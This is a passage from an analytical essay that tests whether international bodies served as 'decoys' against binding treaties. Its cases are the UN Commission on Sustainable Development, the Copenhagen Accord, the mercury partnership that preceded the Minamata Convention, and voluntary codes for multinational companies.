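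The Commission couldn't have done much more on its own authority. Its recommendations went to ECOSOC and then to the General Assembly. It had no programme for carrying them out and no means of holding governments to account. It usually worked by consensus, and Chasek mentions Saudi Arabia on climate change and the Vatican on birth control as delegations that could hold up a text. It still negotiated more than 400 pages in its first five years. By Dimitrov's test it was very nearly empty, because it could not fund or carry out policy and could only propose it to its parent bodies. It occasionally used that power, as when it adopted guidelines on sustainable consumption that the General Assembly then approved.

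### Who came, and who stopped coming

More than 50 ministers and senior officials attended the 1995 session, an unusually high number for a commission under ECOSOC. But most of the ministers who came over the years were environment ministers, who had little say over trade, finance or agriculture at home. Most other delegates were diplomats, who often did not consult the people in their capitals working on the problems under discussion.

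The Commission was most successful at involving groups outside government. Its founding resolution provided for non-governmental organisations "to participate effectively", and from 1998 it set aside 12 hours at the start of its sessions for discussion between governments and groups such as farmers, trade unions, businesses and women's organisations. Dodds says the General Assembly later ran its talks on oceans under the Commission's rules, which gave these groups more access than the Assembly's own rules normally allowed. His career may incline him to value this access highly, but Andresen and Chasek, who are more critical of the Commission, also consider dialogue its best result.

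Chasek describes how campaigners could have influence by attending the Commission, even without a vote. They listened to what their delegates said in New York and reported it to supporters at home, who could then press the government to explain itself. This gave the Commission a little of the accountability that its reporting system lacked. It worked only for countries whose campaigners could afford to attend, and few groups from developing countries could. Many diplomats skipped the dialogues, and nothing linked the discussions to the decisions that followed. Over time, several of the more important environmental organisations stopped attending because they did not take the Commission seriously.

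Governments were also losing confidence in the Commission. A 2006 UN evaluation, which Andresen quotes, found it "far less effective" at integrating environment and development than its founders had promised. Two sessions in its last decade ended without a substantive result. Dodds blamed the long work programme, which fixed topics years in advance and left no room for new ones.

### Did the Commission keep a treaty away?

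Neither Chasek nor Andresen reports that any government rejected a binding proposal on the ground that the Commission already dealt with the matter. Both were assessing the Commission's effectiveness rather than looking for such excuses, so their silence is only moderate evidence that no government made one. The binding proposals that arose while the Commission existed are also relevant.

On hazardous chemicals, the Commission asked for binding rules and governments later agreed to them. A decoy would have had the opposite effect.

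The Commission's work on forests comes closest to the pattern. It set up the forest panel in 1995, and in 1997 its members debated whether to move towards a convention. They could not agree, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that they left the question to the General Assembly's special session that June. The Commission started the talks that led to the UN Forum on Forests. Dodds counts the Forum among the Commission's achievements because it kept governments working on the subject, while Dimitrov regards it as a decoy. But governments postponed a decision on a convention because they disagreed about having one, and there is no sign that anyone cited the Commission itself as a reason not to have one.

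At the 2002 Johannesburg summit, environmental groups demanded but did not get a binding convention on corporate accountability. Andresen does not connect this failure with the Commission. The summit instead favoured voluntary partnerships between governments, companies and other groups, which some critics feared would take pressure off rich states to provide new money. If anything served as an excuse in Johannesburg, it was more likely the partnerships than the Commission.

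The Commission is therefore better described as nearly empty than as a decoy. Supporters of stronger institutions proposed it, the United States and Britain tried to prevent it, and in the best-documented case it helped efforts to make binding law. It may have reduced some of the pressure for money, since developing countries that had asked for large transfers received an annual discussion of finance. Even this is doubtful, because donors who openly blamed a recession for not paying hardly needed the Commission as an excuse.

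### The successor forum and steering without authority

The High-level Political Forum on Sustainable Development replaced the Commission in 2013. Every UN member belongs to the Forum, whereas the Commission had 53 elected members. The Forum meets each year under ECOSOC and every four years under the General Assembly, when heads of state attend. Despite its higher rank, it has hardly any powers that the Commission lacked. It can adopt declarations and offer guidance, and the 2013 General Assembly resolution that set out its format describes its reviews of national progress as voluntary.

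In *The High-Level Political Forum on Sustainable Development* (2015), Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Steven Bernstein accept that states gave the forum little authority and few resources, but argue that it can still achieve something. They recommend that it govern through "orchestration". An orchestrator works through intermediaries that already share its aims, such as UN agencies, campaign groups or business networks, rather than trying to command the governments or companies whose conduct it wants to change. It brings the intermediaries together, endorses their work and coordinates it. They then use their own money, expertise and contacts to influence those governments and companies.

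The old Commission's record offers some support for this. UN agencies divided the work on Agenda 21 among themselves, and coordinating officials used the Commission's thematic headings to assess what each agency was doing. The Commission's work on indicators is a better example. At Rio, many developing countries refused to discuss measuring sustainable development because they feared for their sovereignty. By 1997 the secretariat, working with governments, agencies and outside groups, had more than 120 indicators ready for countries to test voluntarily. In 1993 the G-77 had wanted no one to examine individual reports, but by 1997 governments had begun to present their national experience at sessions and hear comments from others.

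Orchestration depends on intermediaries having some reason to follow, and the Commission's record on this is less encouraging. Andresen notes that institutions with more political weight already dealt with most of its subjects. More than 20 UN bodies worked on fresh water, one of the Commission's priorities. Agencies with their own budgets and governing boards could accept the Commission's guidance when it suited them and otherwise ignore it.

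The practice of presenting national progress survived. Since 2016 governments have given "voluntary national reviews" at the new forum, and nearly every UN member has given at least one. Governments are much more willing to report than they were in 1993, but they have still not accepted a duty to do so.

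## The Copenhagen Accord on climate change

The Copenhagen Accord is a political agreement of about two and a half pages. The leaders of some 25 countries negotiated it on 18 December 2009, the last scheduled day of a UN climate conference. It set a goal of limiting global warming to 2°C, promised money to developing countries and let each government choose its own emission target. Dimitrov regards it as an empty institution, meant to look like a climate deal and to hide the failure to negotiate a treaty. But a handful of governments blocked its adoption, so if it was a decoy, it failed, unlike the UN Forum on Forests.

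### A two-year deadline

Climate negotiators already had two binding treaties to build on. Governments had signed a framework convention at Rio in 1992, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 committed industrialised countries to cut their emissions by an average of 5.2% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. But the United States never ratified the protocol, and developing countries, including China and India, had no targets under it. In Bali in December 2007, governments gave themselves two years to decide what should follow. One working group was already discussing new Kyoto targets, and a second would negotiate long-term cooperation among all countries. The Bali plan called for an "agreed outcome" but did not specify whether this had to be a treaty.

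Some governments clearly wanted a binding treaty. By June 2009, according to IISD's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), Australia, Costa Rica, Japan, Tuvalu and the United States had each proposed a new agreement under the convention, and there were twelve submissions on amending the Kyoto Protocol. The second working group's draft ran to nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets marking disputed passages.

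A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center describes the deadlock behind the bracketed text. The United States would accept legal commitments only if developing countries also took them on. China would accept none, however lenient. The countries with Kyoto targets would not agree to a second round unless the United States and China did their share under a binding agreement. States are therefore harder to sort into treaty advocates and opponents than in the forest talks, because many of them mainly wanted binding rules for other states.

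### Barcelona, November 2009

The last negotiating session before the Copenhagen conference took place in Barcelona from 2 to 6 November. Dimitrov, who joined the EU's climate delegation that year, reports that on 3 November the chair proposed replacing the treaty with a "comprehensive decision". A conference decision needs no ratification and usually creates no legal obligations, but it can cover every subject on the agenda and look like a complete agreement. One delegation objected that if the talks were going to fail, they should fail openly, because an open failure would put more pressure on governments than a disguised one.

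This argument assumes that the disguise would work. It also assumes that public anger would send governments back to the negotiations instead of convincing them that the UN was the wrong place to negotiate.

The first assumption was already doubtful in Barcelona, because it was no secret that the conference might not produce a treaty. IISD's *Summary report, 2–6 November 2009* (2009) said that the legal form was undecided and that some participants expected only a series of decisions, possibly with a mandate to negotiate a binding text in 2010. Others objected to this "lowering of expectations". Rajamani (2010), a legal scholar, cites an Associated Press report of 27 October that the UN was signalling a delay, and a mid-November story whose headline said world leaders thought a binding treaty was out of reach. Forest Peoples Programme, a campaign group, made the same point in its *Barcelona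 Climate Change Talks Update* (2009).

Officials sounded more hopeful. IISD's *Barcelona Climate Change Talks 2009* (2009) reported that Michael Zammit Cutajar, who chaired the group on long-term cooperation, closed its Barcelona session by expressing his "firm conviction" that a strong outcome was possible. He did not promise that this outcome would be a treaty.

Dimitrov later told The Ecopolitics Podcast that states had agreed before Copenhagen that it would produce no binding obligations, but this overstates how far they agreed. On the opening day, Grenada said for the small island states that a merely political outcome was inadequate, and Tuvalu was still asking for two binding protocols after the first week. Dimitrov's account of Barcelona adds evidence of motive to the public record, because it describes negotiators weighing an open failure against a disguised one a month before Copenhagen,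 but the published reports do not confirm it.

### Two weeks in Copenhagen

The proposals for a new protocol stalled on 9 December, the third day of the conference and nine days before the Accord existed. India, China and Saudi Arabia opposed any new protocol, and China said governments should concentrate on carrying out the convention and the Kyoto Protocol. Connie Hedegaard, the Danish minister presiding, suggested a formal group to discuss the proposals. Small island states and several others supported her, but Saudi Arabia, India, China and their allies refused, so she could hold only informal consultations. These produced no agreement even on how to proceed.

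Procedural disputes used up much of the remaining time. On 14 December African and other poor countries halted most of the talks in protest at what they saw as neglect of the Kyoto Protocol. Two days later the Danish hosts announced their own compromise texts. Many delegations insisted on using only the drafts from the working groups, and the dispute took up a whole day. Some delegates thought it was a mistake to insist on those drafts, because they were too long and had too much bracketed, unagreed wording for any head of government to negotiate from.

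About 115 heads of state and government came to Copenhagen. On 18 December a small group of them, with ministers and other senior delegates, set aside the long drafts and wrote the Accord. US President Barack Obama announced it before flying home, and many delegates learned of it from the internet. According to Third World Resurgence, a magazine critical of the process, the media reported statements by Obama and British Prime Minister Gordon Brown as if the conference had adopted a deal.

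At three in the morning, the other delegations were asked to accept the text. Lars Løkke Rasmussen, the Danish prime minister, who had taken over as chair, gave them an hour to read it. Tuvalu refused, saying that the text had no scientific basis and did not guarantee that the Kyoto Protocol would continue. Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan also objected. The Venezuelan delegate, Claudia Salerno, raised a bloodied hand and asked whether sovereign states had to bleed to be heard.

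Rajamani attributes this revolt partly to the choice of countries for the small group. The hosts had left out ALBA, the left-wing Latin American alliance to which four of the six objectors belonged, presumably because its members opposed carbon markets and might have prevented any deal. The hosts gambled that ALBA would accept the result afterwards, but it did not. Exclusion does not explain every objection, however, since Sudan objected despite having been in the small group.

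Six objectors were enough to stop the Accord because governments had never agreed on a voting rule for the climate convention. Papua New Guinea had asked on the first day for decisions by a two-thirds majority, without success. After more than seven hours, delegates settled on a decision that merely "takes note" of the Accord and lets countries add their names to it. Robert Orr, a senior UN official, called this shorthand for acceptance, according to *A Grudging Accord Climate Talks* (Revkin and Broder, 2009). The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky (2010) was more careful, explaining in *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord* that the wording gave the text some status in the UN process, but less than approval would have.

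### Why treaty advocates supported a weak text

The EU, most small island states and the African group had all wanted more than the Accord offered, yet they urged the conference to adopt it. Dimitrov argues that they did so because officials had to protect their ministers and leaders from the embarrassment of going home with nothing, and even a weak text looked better than none. Denmark made this problem worse by inviting so many leaders. *Copenhagen and the Consequences*, an article in Intereconomics, describes how officials made little progress in the first week because they expected their superiors to rescue the talks. Ministers were then caught between these officials and heads of state who had little time and did not know the subject well.

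Supporters also had substantive reasons for backing the Accord. It promised developing countries about $30 billion for 2010–2012 and set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020. The British delegate told the plenary that it could either start this funding or wreck the conference. The Maldives regretted the lack of a 1.5°C limit but pleaded with other developing countries to keep the document as a basis for a binding instrument in 2010. France also hoped the Accord would spur a binding agreement.

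These statements do not sound like attempts to avoid a treaty, but they are weak evidence against Dimitrov's argument, because a government trying to save face would also have called a poor text a step forward. Many delegations probably had both motives.

The Accord's lack of a treaty deadline, reported by Revkin and Broder, gives his reading more support. The EU had asked for a binding agreement either in Copenhagen or by a fixed date in 2010. Papua New Guinea complained in the plenary that some developing countries had sent officials instead of leaders to the small group, and that these officials had struck out much of the substance. If they also struck out a deadline, they deliberately removed the link between the Accord and a treaty. The public record doesn't settle who left out the deadline or why.

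The Accord was a poor way of hiding failure. According to early headlines, leaders had sealed a deal. But on 19 December, the day the conference closed, Revkin and Broder described the text in the New York Times as a statement of intention and not a binding pledge, and wrote that many delegates were leaving in a sour mood. IISD reported that most delegates were disappointed and that many considered the provisions on rich countries' emissions a step backwards from Kyoto.

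The Accord was nearly empty on emissions, since each industrialised country could choose its own target, base year and accounting rules. It had more content on finance and scrutiny. It provided for a Green Climate Fund and three other new bodies, and larger developing countries accepted some international examination of their climate plans. But because the conference had not adopted the text, nobody was sure who had the authority to carry out these provisions.

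### Did the rejection keep the talks alive?

Dimitrov came to think that the Accord's rejection was fortunate because governments could not present it as the world's answer to climate change and had to continue real negotiations. Soon after the conference, he had written in *Inside Copenhagen* that the failure was worse than delegates' worst-case scenario and had damaged the UN process. His later view may be right, but the benefits were not obvious to him at first, even though he had attended the conference.

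The conference's decisions count against his later view. On 19 December governments separately extended both working groups for another year and told them to continue from their existing drafts. The proposals for new protocols went automatically onto the 2010 agenda. The Accord endorsed extending the working groups, so adopting it would not have ended the talks.

Adoption could still have changed the subject of the talks. According to Rajamani, Switzerland proposed in February 2010 that the negotiating text should put the Accord into operation. If the full conference had adopted the Accord, that proposal would have been harder to resist, and negotiators might have set aside the longer drafts.

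In Cancún in December 2010, governments adopted, over Bolivia's objection, a set of decisions that contained the Accord's temperature goal, finance promise and system of national pledges. These decisions were not a treaty. A year later in Durban, governments agreed to negotiate a new agreement with legal force by 2015, which suggests that adopting such a package was not enough to relieve the pressure for binding rules. Dimitrov considers the Cancún decisions very substantive, and could reply that they were therefore no decoy. But much of that substance came from the Accord, which would then deserve some of the credit.

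Dimitrov's own account of Durban suggests a simpler reason for the new mandate. In *Inside Durban*, slides for a lecture at the London School of Economics, Dimitrov (2011) listed China's turn towards a global treaty as "the big breakthrough", alongside the EU's new assertiveness. If China's position was the main obstacle in 2009, a change in that position could revive the treaty whatever had happened to the Accord. The EU may have become more assertive because Copenhagen had gone so badly, which would partly vindicate the delegation that preferred an open failure, but Dimitrov does not make that connection in the slides.

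### The Accord as a first step

If the Accord was a decoy, treaty opponents should have embraced and cited it, and its promises should have lapsed once attention moved elsewhere. If it was a first step, its supporters should have kept asking for a binding text, and later, firmer agreements should have included its provisions.

China and India, which had opposed a new protocol, did not embrace the Accord. In January 2010 both sent the UN their plans for limiting emissions without mentioning it, and ministers from China, India, Brazil and South Africa described it as a political understanding on some contentious issues. In Copenhagen, China had deflected the call for a new protocol by pointing to the existing treaties, not to a voluntary arrangement. This evidence is limited, because the conference had declined to adopt the Accord, so it would have been a poor excuse for any country to refuse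 a new protocol.

The Accord's provisions reappeared in later agreements. The Cancún decisions included its 2°C goal, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 tightened this to "well below" 2°C. The Paris Agreement also added an aim of 1.5°C, which the Accord had mentioned only as a subject for later review. Governments set up the Green Climate Fund in Cancún, and in Paris they extended the $100 billion goal to 2025. The biggest change was that the Paris Agreement made submitting a national pledge a legal duty, whereas under the Accord it had been voluntary.

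In February 2010, when most commentators were still disappointed, Bodansky called the Accord a "potentially significant breakthrough". China, India, Brazil and South Africa had agreed for the first time to list their pledges in an international document and to accept some outside scrutiny. This began to weaken the division between rich and poor countries that had kept the United States out of Kyoto and the emerging economies free of targets. By 10 February, more than 90 countries, responsible for over 80% of global emissions, had submitted plans or expressed support.

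His forecast was less successful. He thought the Accord might remain the high point of climate diplomacy for some time, because ordinary negotiators would not soon achieve more than world leaders had under intense public attention. But negotiators formally approved the Accord's main provisions within ten months.

The record better supports reading the Accord as a first step, though a later treaty could resemble the Accord without deriving from it. The United States had advocated national pledges before Copenhagen, and the EU had opened the conference by calling for €100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. A treaty acceptable to both the United States and China might have taken much the same form without the Accord. The Accord probably contributed early agreement among the largest emitters on a model they could all accept.

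Kyoto had obliged industrialised countries to achieve their targets, whereas the duties that became binding after Copenhagen are mostly to submit plans and report on them. The Accord may have weakened the eventual treaty more than it delayed it, which is a different harm from the one Dimitrov describes. But the negotiators who rejected pledges in 2009 had no alternative that both China and the United States would accept, and the Belfer Center brief concludes that the Accord achieved about as much as anyone could reasonably have expected.

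### Is the Paris Agreement hollow?

Some critics extend the charge of emptiness to the Paris Agreement. In *COP27*, a 2023 article for the Cairo Review, Jacques calls the agreement "an empty institution, par excellence". Governments must have a pledge but have no legal duty to achieve it. Each new pledge must go further than the last, but the agreement sets no minimum increase, so a trivial improvement would satisfy it. He contrasts this with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose binding limits have become steadily stricter. He also points out that rich countries broke their Copenhagen promise to provide $100 billion a year by 2020. By the OECD's count, they first reached that sum in 2022.

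Dimitrov judges the Paris Agreement less harshly because he gives more weight to countries' duty to make each new plan stricter. He also told The Ecopolitics Podcast that ozone depletion was easier to negotiate. The chemicals that damage the ozone layer came from a few industries that governments could identify and regulate, while greenhouse gases come from nearly everything a modern society does.

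Much of this dispute is about definitions. Jacques considers an institution empty if it lacks substantial binding limits, and Paris qualifies by that standard. It does not qualify under Dimitrov's stricter test, because it makes policy by obliging every member to have a climate plan. Jacques's evidence on results is harder to dismiss. A UN assessment in 2022 found that the pledges then in force would let emissions rise by 10.6% between 2010 and 2030 and lead to about 2.5°C of warming by the end of the century. The outlook was slightly better than in the previous year's assessment, but the projected warming was still well above the limit that leaders had accepted in Copenhagen.

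## Mercury: a voluntary partnership followed by a treaty

Mercury is a toxic metal that air and water carry across borders. Much of it comes from burning coal and from small-scale gold mining, and manufacturers have used it in batteries, lamps, thermometers and dental fillings. Its most toxic form, methylmercury, builds up in large predatory fish and passes to the people who eat them. The effects are worst for unborn babies and small children, according to *World governments support breakthrough agreement on mercury* (2009), a press release from the Zero Mercury Working Group, a coalition of campaign groups. Mercury can disrupt the development of a fetus's nervous system and also damages the brain and nerves of adults. In the 1950s and 1960s, waste from a chemical factory poisoned thousands of people in and around Minamata, Japan.

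From 2003 to 2008 the United States and several other governments resisted a treaty on mercury and promoted voluntary partnerships instead. In 2009 governments agreed to negotiate a treaty anyway, and the resulting Minamata Convention has been in force since 2017.

### Partnerships first, 2003–2007

The decisions were up to UNEP's Governing Council, which had 58 members and held a regular session every two years. In 2001 it ordered a global assessment of mercury. *From Arctic Science to International Law* (Platjouw, Steindal and Borch, 2018) traces the push for a treaty mainly to research on harm to people and the environment in the Arctic. After UNEP finished its assessment in 2002, Norway and Switzerland proposed a binding instrument (Eriksen and Perrez, *The Minamata Convention*, 2014).

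In February 2003 the Council agreed that the evidence justified immediate national action. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 February 2003* (2003), the EU and Norway also asked for wording that would allow a treaty proposal at the next session, but the United States, Australia and New Zealand objected that resources should go to immediate action. The Council then invited governments to submit their views, with the aim of developing a binding instrument, a non-binding one or something else.

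Two years later the United States, Australia, Japan and Canada called for partnerships between governments, companies and other groups. Canada, unlike the other three, asked the Council not to rule out a treaty. The EU accepted partnerships only as a supplement to binding rules. The G-77 and China thought treaty talks premature, partly because many developing countries knew little about the mercury problem. They also doubted partnerships would work, since those launched at the Johannesburg summit had a poor record. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21–25 February 2005* (2005), the Council urged governments and companies to form partnerships. But it also concluded that further long-term international action was necessary and scheduled a review for 2007 that would consider a binding instrument.

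By 2007 the African states had joined the EU, Norway and Switzerland in advocating a treaty. These states argued that voluntary action did not reduce mercury use or affect the mercury trade. China and India sided with the United States. In AFP's *UN Forum Makes Limited Progress On Mercury Emissions* (2007), Donald Hannah, who co-chaired the talks on chemicals, said fast-growing coal-producing countries saw a binding treaty as a threat to their development.

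The Council asked UNEP to strengthen the partnerships, and it set up a working group to compare voluntary measures with legal instruments. The group had to report to the 2009 session, which would then "take a decision on the matter". The Engineer's trade press report *Tackling global mercury pollution* said that governments would judge after two years whether the voluntary scheme had worked or whether to start treaty talks.

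This compromise took some pressure off treaty opponents. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–9 February 2007* (2007) reports that some delegates thought it "deflated much of the steam driving the European locomotive". The Zero Mercury Working Group complained that governments' actions had not matched their words, but welcomed the new working group.

### What the partnerships did

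UNEP's Global Mercury Partnership brought together projects on small-scale gold mining, coal combustion and the chlor-alkali industry, which has long used mercury to make chlorine. In October 2008, the partners who presented their work included the United States, Japan, an Italian research institute, the International Energy Agency's clean coal centre and Kyrgyzstan, which still mined mercury. UNEP was also testing a toolkit to help governments estimate how much mercury their countries release.

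At a session in 2005, the United States pledged more than $1 million for UNEP's mercury programme and the partnerships. This was modest compared with the $144 million the session approved for UNEP's general programme over two years. The partnership's influence on the treaty talks is easier to trace than its effect on pollution.

The partnership carried out projects, so it was not an empty institution. But treaty opponents had proposed it, and some of them made it a decoy by using it as an argument against binding rules. In October 2008, China said that UNEP's existing mercury programme was more important than a new binding instrument, and India praised what voluntary action had achieved.

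### Two options for the Council

At its first meeting, in Bangkok in November 2007, the working group commissioned seven studies from UNEP's secretariat. One concluded that the world could meet its demand for mercury without newly mined metal from Kyrgyzstan. Another listed the main products and processes that used mercury, along with their substitutes and the experience of those who had switched to them.

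The secretariat also wrote a paper, on its own initiative, on what a mercury policy might contain. It covered supply, demand, trade, emissions, waste and storage, but left open whether the measures would be binding. Earlier talks had stalled on that question, and the paper let delegates discuss what to do about mercury before they settled the legal form. When the group met again in Nairobi in October 2008, the proposed measures attracted broad support, though delegates did not agree on the details.

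The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–10 October 2008* (2008) counted about 90 countries in favour of a new, separate convention. The advocates of voluntary measures were fewer and were divided among three alternatives. One was an American proposal, the Programmatic Organizational Structure on Mercury, which had a light structure that governments could set up immediately. Some participants suspected that it was a "straw man" to gain time until the American presidential election.

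If they were right, this proposal was closer to a deliberate decoy than the partnership was, because the United States made it when a treaty already had wide support. The American delegation said it was responding to criticism of earlier voluntary measures. It also doubted the value of a binding instrument that the United States could not join, but according to the Bulletin it did not oppose creating one.

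The working group sent the Council two options, a convention and enhanced voluntary measures, with the advantages and disadvantages of each.

### The decision of February 2009

Barack Obama took office on 20 January 2009, and the Council met in Nairobi less than four weeks later. Most participants expected the American position to change, but they were still surprised when the delegation gave a binding instrument its unreserved support, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–20 February 2009* (2009). Australia, Canada, Argentina and Mexico soon followed. The Bulletin described a "domino effect" among countries that had been content to let the Americans do "the unpleasant work" of opposing proposals.

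China and India, supported by Indonesia and Pakistan, continued to argue that a binding instrument was unnecessary. They wanted to put off the decision on a negotiating committee until a later session. After a night of talks in a small group, they agreed to the committee on condition that it first met in 2010 instead of 2009. India also tried to limit the committee's work to intentional emissions, which would have left out coal. Switzerland replied that emissions from coal were intentional, because everyone knew that burning it released mercury. Delegates settled on "anthropogenic" emissions, those caused by human activity, which kept coal within the mandate.

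China and India therefore dropped their main objection in exchange for a one-year delay. The mandate made this easier because it allowed the treaty to combine binding and voluntary measures and required negotiators to consider flexibility and the cost of alternatives. Agreeing to negotiate did not yet commit any country to limits on coal.

Better information may also have mattered. In *Why negotiate a legally binding mercury convention?*, Andresen, Rosendal and Skjærseth (2013) study why the United States and the emerging economies changed their positions, and credit UNEP's secretariat with leadership through new evidence of how serious the problem was. In *Mercury pollution in China*, Rosendal, Andresen and colleagues describe how Chinese authorities, who once did not consider mercury a significant problem, came to base their policy on research. But China was still arguing against a treaty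 when the 2009 session began, so its sudden isolation probably explains the timing of its concession better than a gradual change in its domestic policy does.

### The Minamata Convention

Governments adopted the convention in Japan on 10 October 2013, and it entered into force on 16 August 2017. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Curtain raiser* (2016), the convention bans new mercury mines, phases out existing ones, includes measures to control air emissions, and regulates small-scale gold mining. It remains in force, and more than 140 countries have joined it.

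The treaty's provisions on gold mining are among the hardest to put into practice. IISD reports that more than 500,000 people in seven countries work in small-scale mining, most of it informal. Many of them are poor, and they use mercury because it is the cheapest way to extract gold. A week before the signing, Legal Planet's commentary *A new treaty on global mercury* (2013) called the treaty "not much, but better than nothing".

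### Why mercury got a treaty

The clearest evidence is for the change of government in Washington. In October 2008 about 90 countries wanted a convention but could not get agreement to negotiate one. Four months later the United States had switched sides, at least four other governments had followed, and the Council agreed within a week. Little else had happened in between that could explain such a rapid change. The financial crisis gave ministers a reason to talk about a greener economy, but no particular reason to regulate mercury.

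But an American change of mind was not always enough. Ten months later, with the same American president in office, China and India still refused a new climate protocol in Copenhagen. There the United States made its commitments depend on theirs, while on mercury it had offered its support without that condition.

The scheduled reviews let governments use the political opening quickly. The Council met every two years and could have returned to mercury without a review clause, but the 2007 decision gave the working group two years to prepare options and required the Council to choose among them. A new administration could hardly have organised that preparation in four weeks. A review date could not produce agreement by itself, however. The five-year review promised for forests ended without a treaty, and the mercury reviews of 2005 and 2007 led only to further reviews.

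Treaty advocates also persisted for six years. Norway, Switzerland and the EU called for a treaty at every regular session from 2003, and African, Latin American and eastern European states joined them over time. Without these advocates, the new American government might have had no proposal to support. Their numbers alone did not overcome the opposition, as the deadlock of October 2008 showed.

Substitutes for mercury in many products made a treaty cheaper to comply with, but they helped less with coal and small-scale gold mining, two of the largest sources. The Council's treatment of lead and cadmium also suggests that substitutes were not decisive. At its 2009 session it encouraged governments to promote alternatives to both metals, yet it did not open treaty talks on either. The EU wanted the option of adding them to the mercury negotiations later, while the United States and Japan resisted.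 The state of the science also differed, since UNEP had documented the global spread of mercury by 2002, but in 2009 the Council was still asking it to fill gaps in the data on lead and cadmium.

### Did the partnership delay the treaty or help it?

The main evidence that the partnership delayed a treaty comes from the 2007 session, where some delegates thought the practical measures had weakened the European campaign. Before then, a treaty was unlikely with or without partnerships, because the developing countries did not yet want to negotiate one. The partnership could therefore have caused a delay of about two years. Even that is doubtful, since the United States, China, India, Japan, Australia and Canada all opposed a commitment to binding rules in 2007, and would probably have done so even without a voluntary scheme to offer.

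There is better evidence that the partnership helped once negotiations on the convention had begun. In *Transnational Public-Private Partnerships as Learning Facilitators*, Sun used UN documents, interviews with insiders and counterfactual reasoning, and found that technical information from the partners sped up agreement on several issues and changed what governments agreed to. The influence was greater in project areas that involved a wide range of participants and coordinated their work with the negotiations. Interviewees who took part in a partnership may overrate it, but the study also drew on written records of the talks.

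These findings concern the treaty's content but do not show that the partnership led governments to negotiate one. The American reversal followed an election, and the EU had called partnerships insufficient in 2005, before anyone had much experience with them. The partnership probably made little difference to the 2009 decision.

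## Codes of conduct for multinational companies

The mercury convention binds governments, which then have to regulate their own industries. Multinational companies are harder to regulate this way because no single government controls everything they do. Since the 1970s there have been three attempts to write binding international rules for them, and each time governments could point to a voluntary text instead.

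Kalimo and Staal (2014), in *"Softness" in International Instruments*, ask whether soft law can regulate multinational companies where national law falls short. Poorer countries compete for foreign investment and are often reluctant to attach conditions to it, while the law of a company's home country mostly doesn't apply abroad. In 2011, after 18 years of litigation, an Ecuadorian judge ordered the oil company Chevron to pay $18 billion for contamination. By then Chevron had few assets left in Ecuador, and it took the dispute to international arbitration under an investment treaty between Ecuador and the United States.

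### The UN code and the OECD Guidelines

The demand for a UN code grew out of a scandal in Chile, where the American company ITT had interfered in politics. In 1972 President Salvador Allende denounced the power of such companies before the General Assembly. The UN then created a Commission on Transnational Corporations, which formed a working group in March 1976 to draft a code of conduct. That year the OECD countries adopted a declaration on investment that included voluntary guidelines for multinational companies.

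The timing looks suspicious, and *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations* (Sauvant, 2014) partly supports this suspicion. Karl Sauvant, who worked for the UN centre that serviced the talks, writes that rich countries had "no pressing interest" in UN rules for their companies, because they had capable courts and regulators at home, the OECD Guidelines, and a similar voluntary declaration from the International Labour Organization. OECD members also coordinated their positions on the UN code in an informal group.

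This is evidence of what rich countries needed, but it doesn't establish why they wrote the Guidelines. The same OECD declaration also covered how member governments should treat foreign investors, which was useful to those governments whatever happened at the UN. Rich countries also had reasons to want a UN code. According to Sauvant, they hoped a code supported by all countries would reduce worldwide criticism of their companies, and they wanted it to protect investors against nationalisation and other interference by host governments.

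The talks on the code failed even after developing countries conceded that it could be voluntary, according to John Ruggie's *Quo Vadis* (2014), an article for the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB). Ruggie, a political scientist who followed the talks as a young academic and later wrote the UN's Guiding Principles, recalled that developing countries refused to let the code cover their own national and state-owned firms. OECD countries, in turn, were not satisfied with what developing countries offered foreign investors, especially on compensation after nationalisation. By the mid-1980s many developing countries were in debt and competing for the investment they had wanted to control. The talks ended in 1993, while governments were loosening their rules on foreign investment, according to IHRB's *Looking Back, Looking Ahead* (2016).

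If governments could not agree even on a voluntary code, the OECD Guidelines are unlikely to have been the main obstacle to a binding one. Rich countries meanwhile got much of the protection they wanted through bilateral investment treaties. There were 131 of these treaties by 1980 and many more later. They gave companies enforceable rights against host governments, while companies' international duties remained voluntary.

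A narrower proposal from the same period did become law, first through the OECD. The United States had asked the UN for an agreement on illicit payments, but few other countries were interested and the General Assembly took no action on the draft in 1979. The OECD's convention against bribing foreign officials entered into force in 1999, and a broader UN convention against corruption followed in 2005.

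### The Norms and the Guiding Principles

The next attempt came from UN human rights experts. *Human Rights Principles and Responsibilities for Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises* (UN Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, 2002) records that a working group decided in August 1999 to consider a code for companies. In 2003 the experts completed their Norms, which worded companies' human rights duties as obligations. The Commission on Human Rights, a body of governments, declined to adopt them in 2004. It said it had never asked for the text, which as a draft had "no legal standing".

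That decision did not rely on any voluntary code. Ruggie became the UN's special representative only in 2005, after the Commission had set the Norms aside, so his Guiding Principles cannot have been written to stop them. But his work replaced the Norms, and he rejected their approach. *Joint business response to IGWG elements paper* (2017), by business groups, cites his 2006 warning against transferring states' duties to companies.

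Under the 31 Guiding Principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. To meet their responsibility, companies should carry out due diligence, which means finding out how their activities and business relationships harm people and then dealing with the harm. The Human Rights Council, which had replaced the Commission, endorsed the Principles unanimously in June 2011.

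Before the Council acted, campaign groups complained in FIDH's *Joint Civil Society Statement* that the draft follow-up resolution concentrated on spreading and applying the Principles. They wanted the new expert body to examine allegations of abuse and identify gaps in legal protection. The Council instead told its five experts to promote the Principles, according to Mohamadieh's *Process set up to elaborate legal instrument on TNCs*. At the same session, Ecuador said that the Principles were only a guide and that the UN should keep working on binding standards.

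The lack of a mandate to look for legal gaps favoured treaty opponents, because a body with that mandate would probably have produced arguments for a treaty. Governments also dislike complaints bodies for other reasons, so the omission doesn't prove that treaty opponents intended this effect.

### The vote of June 2014

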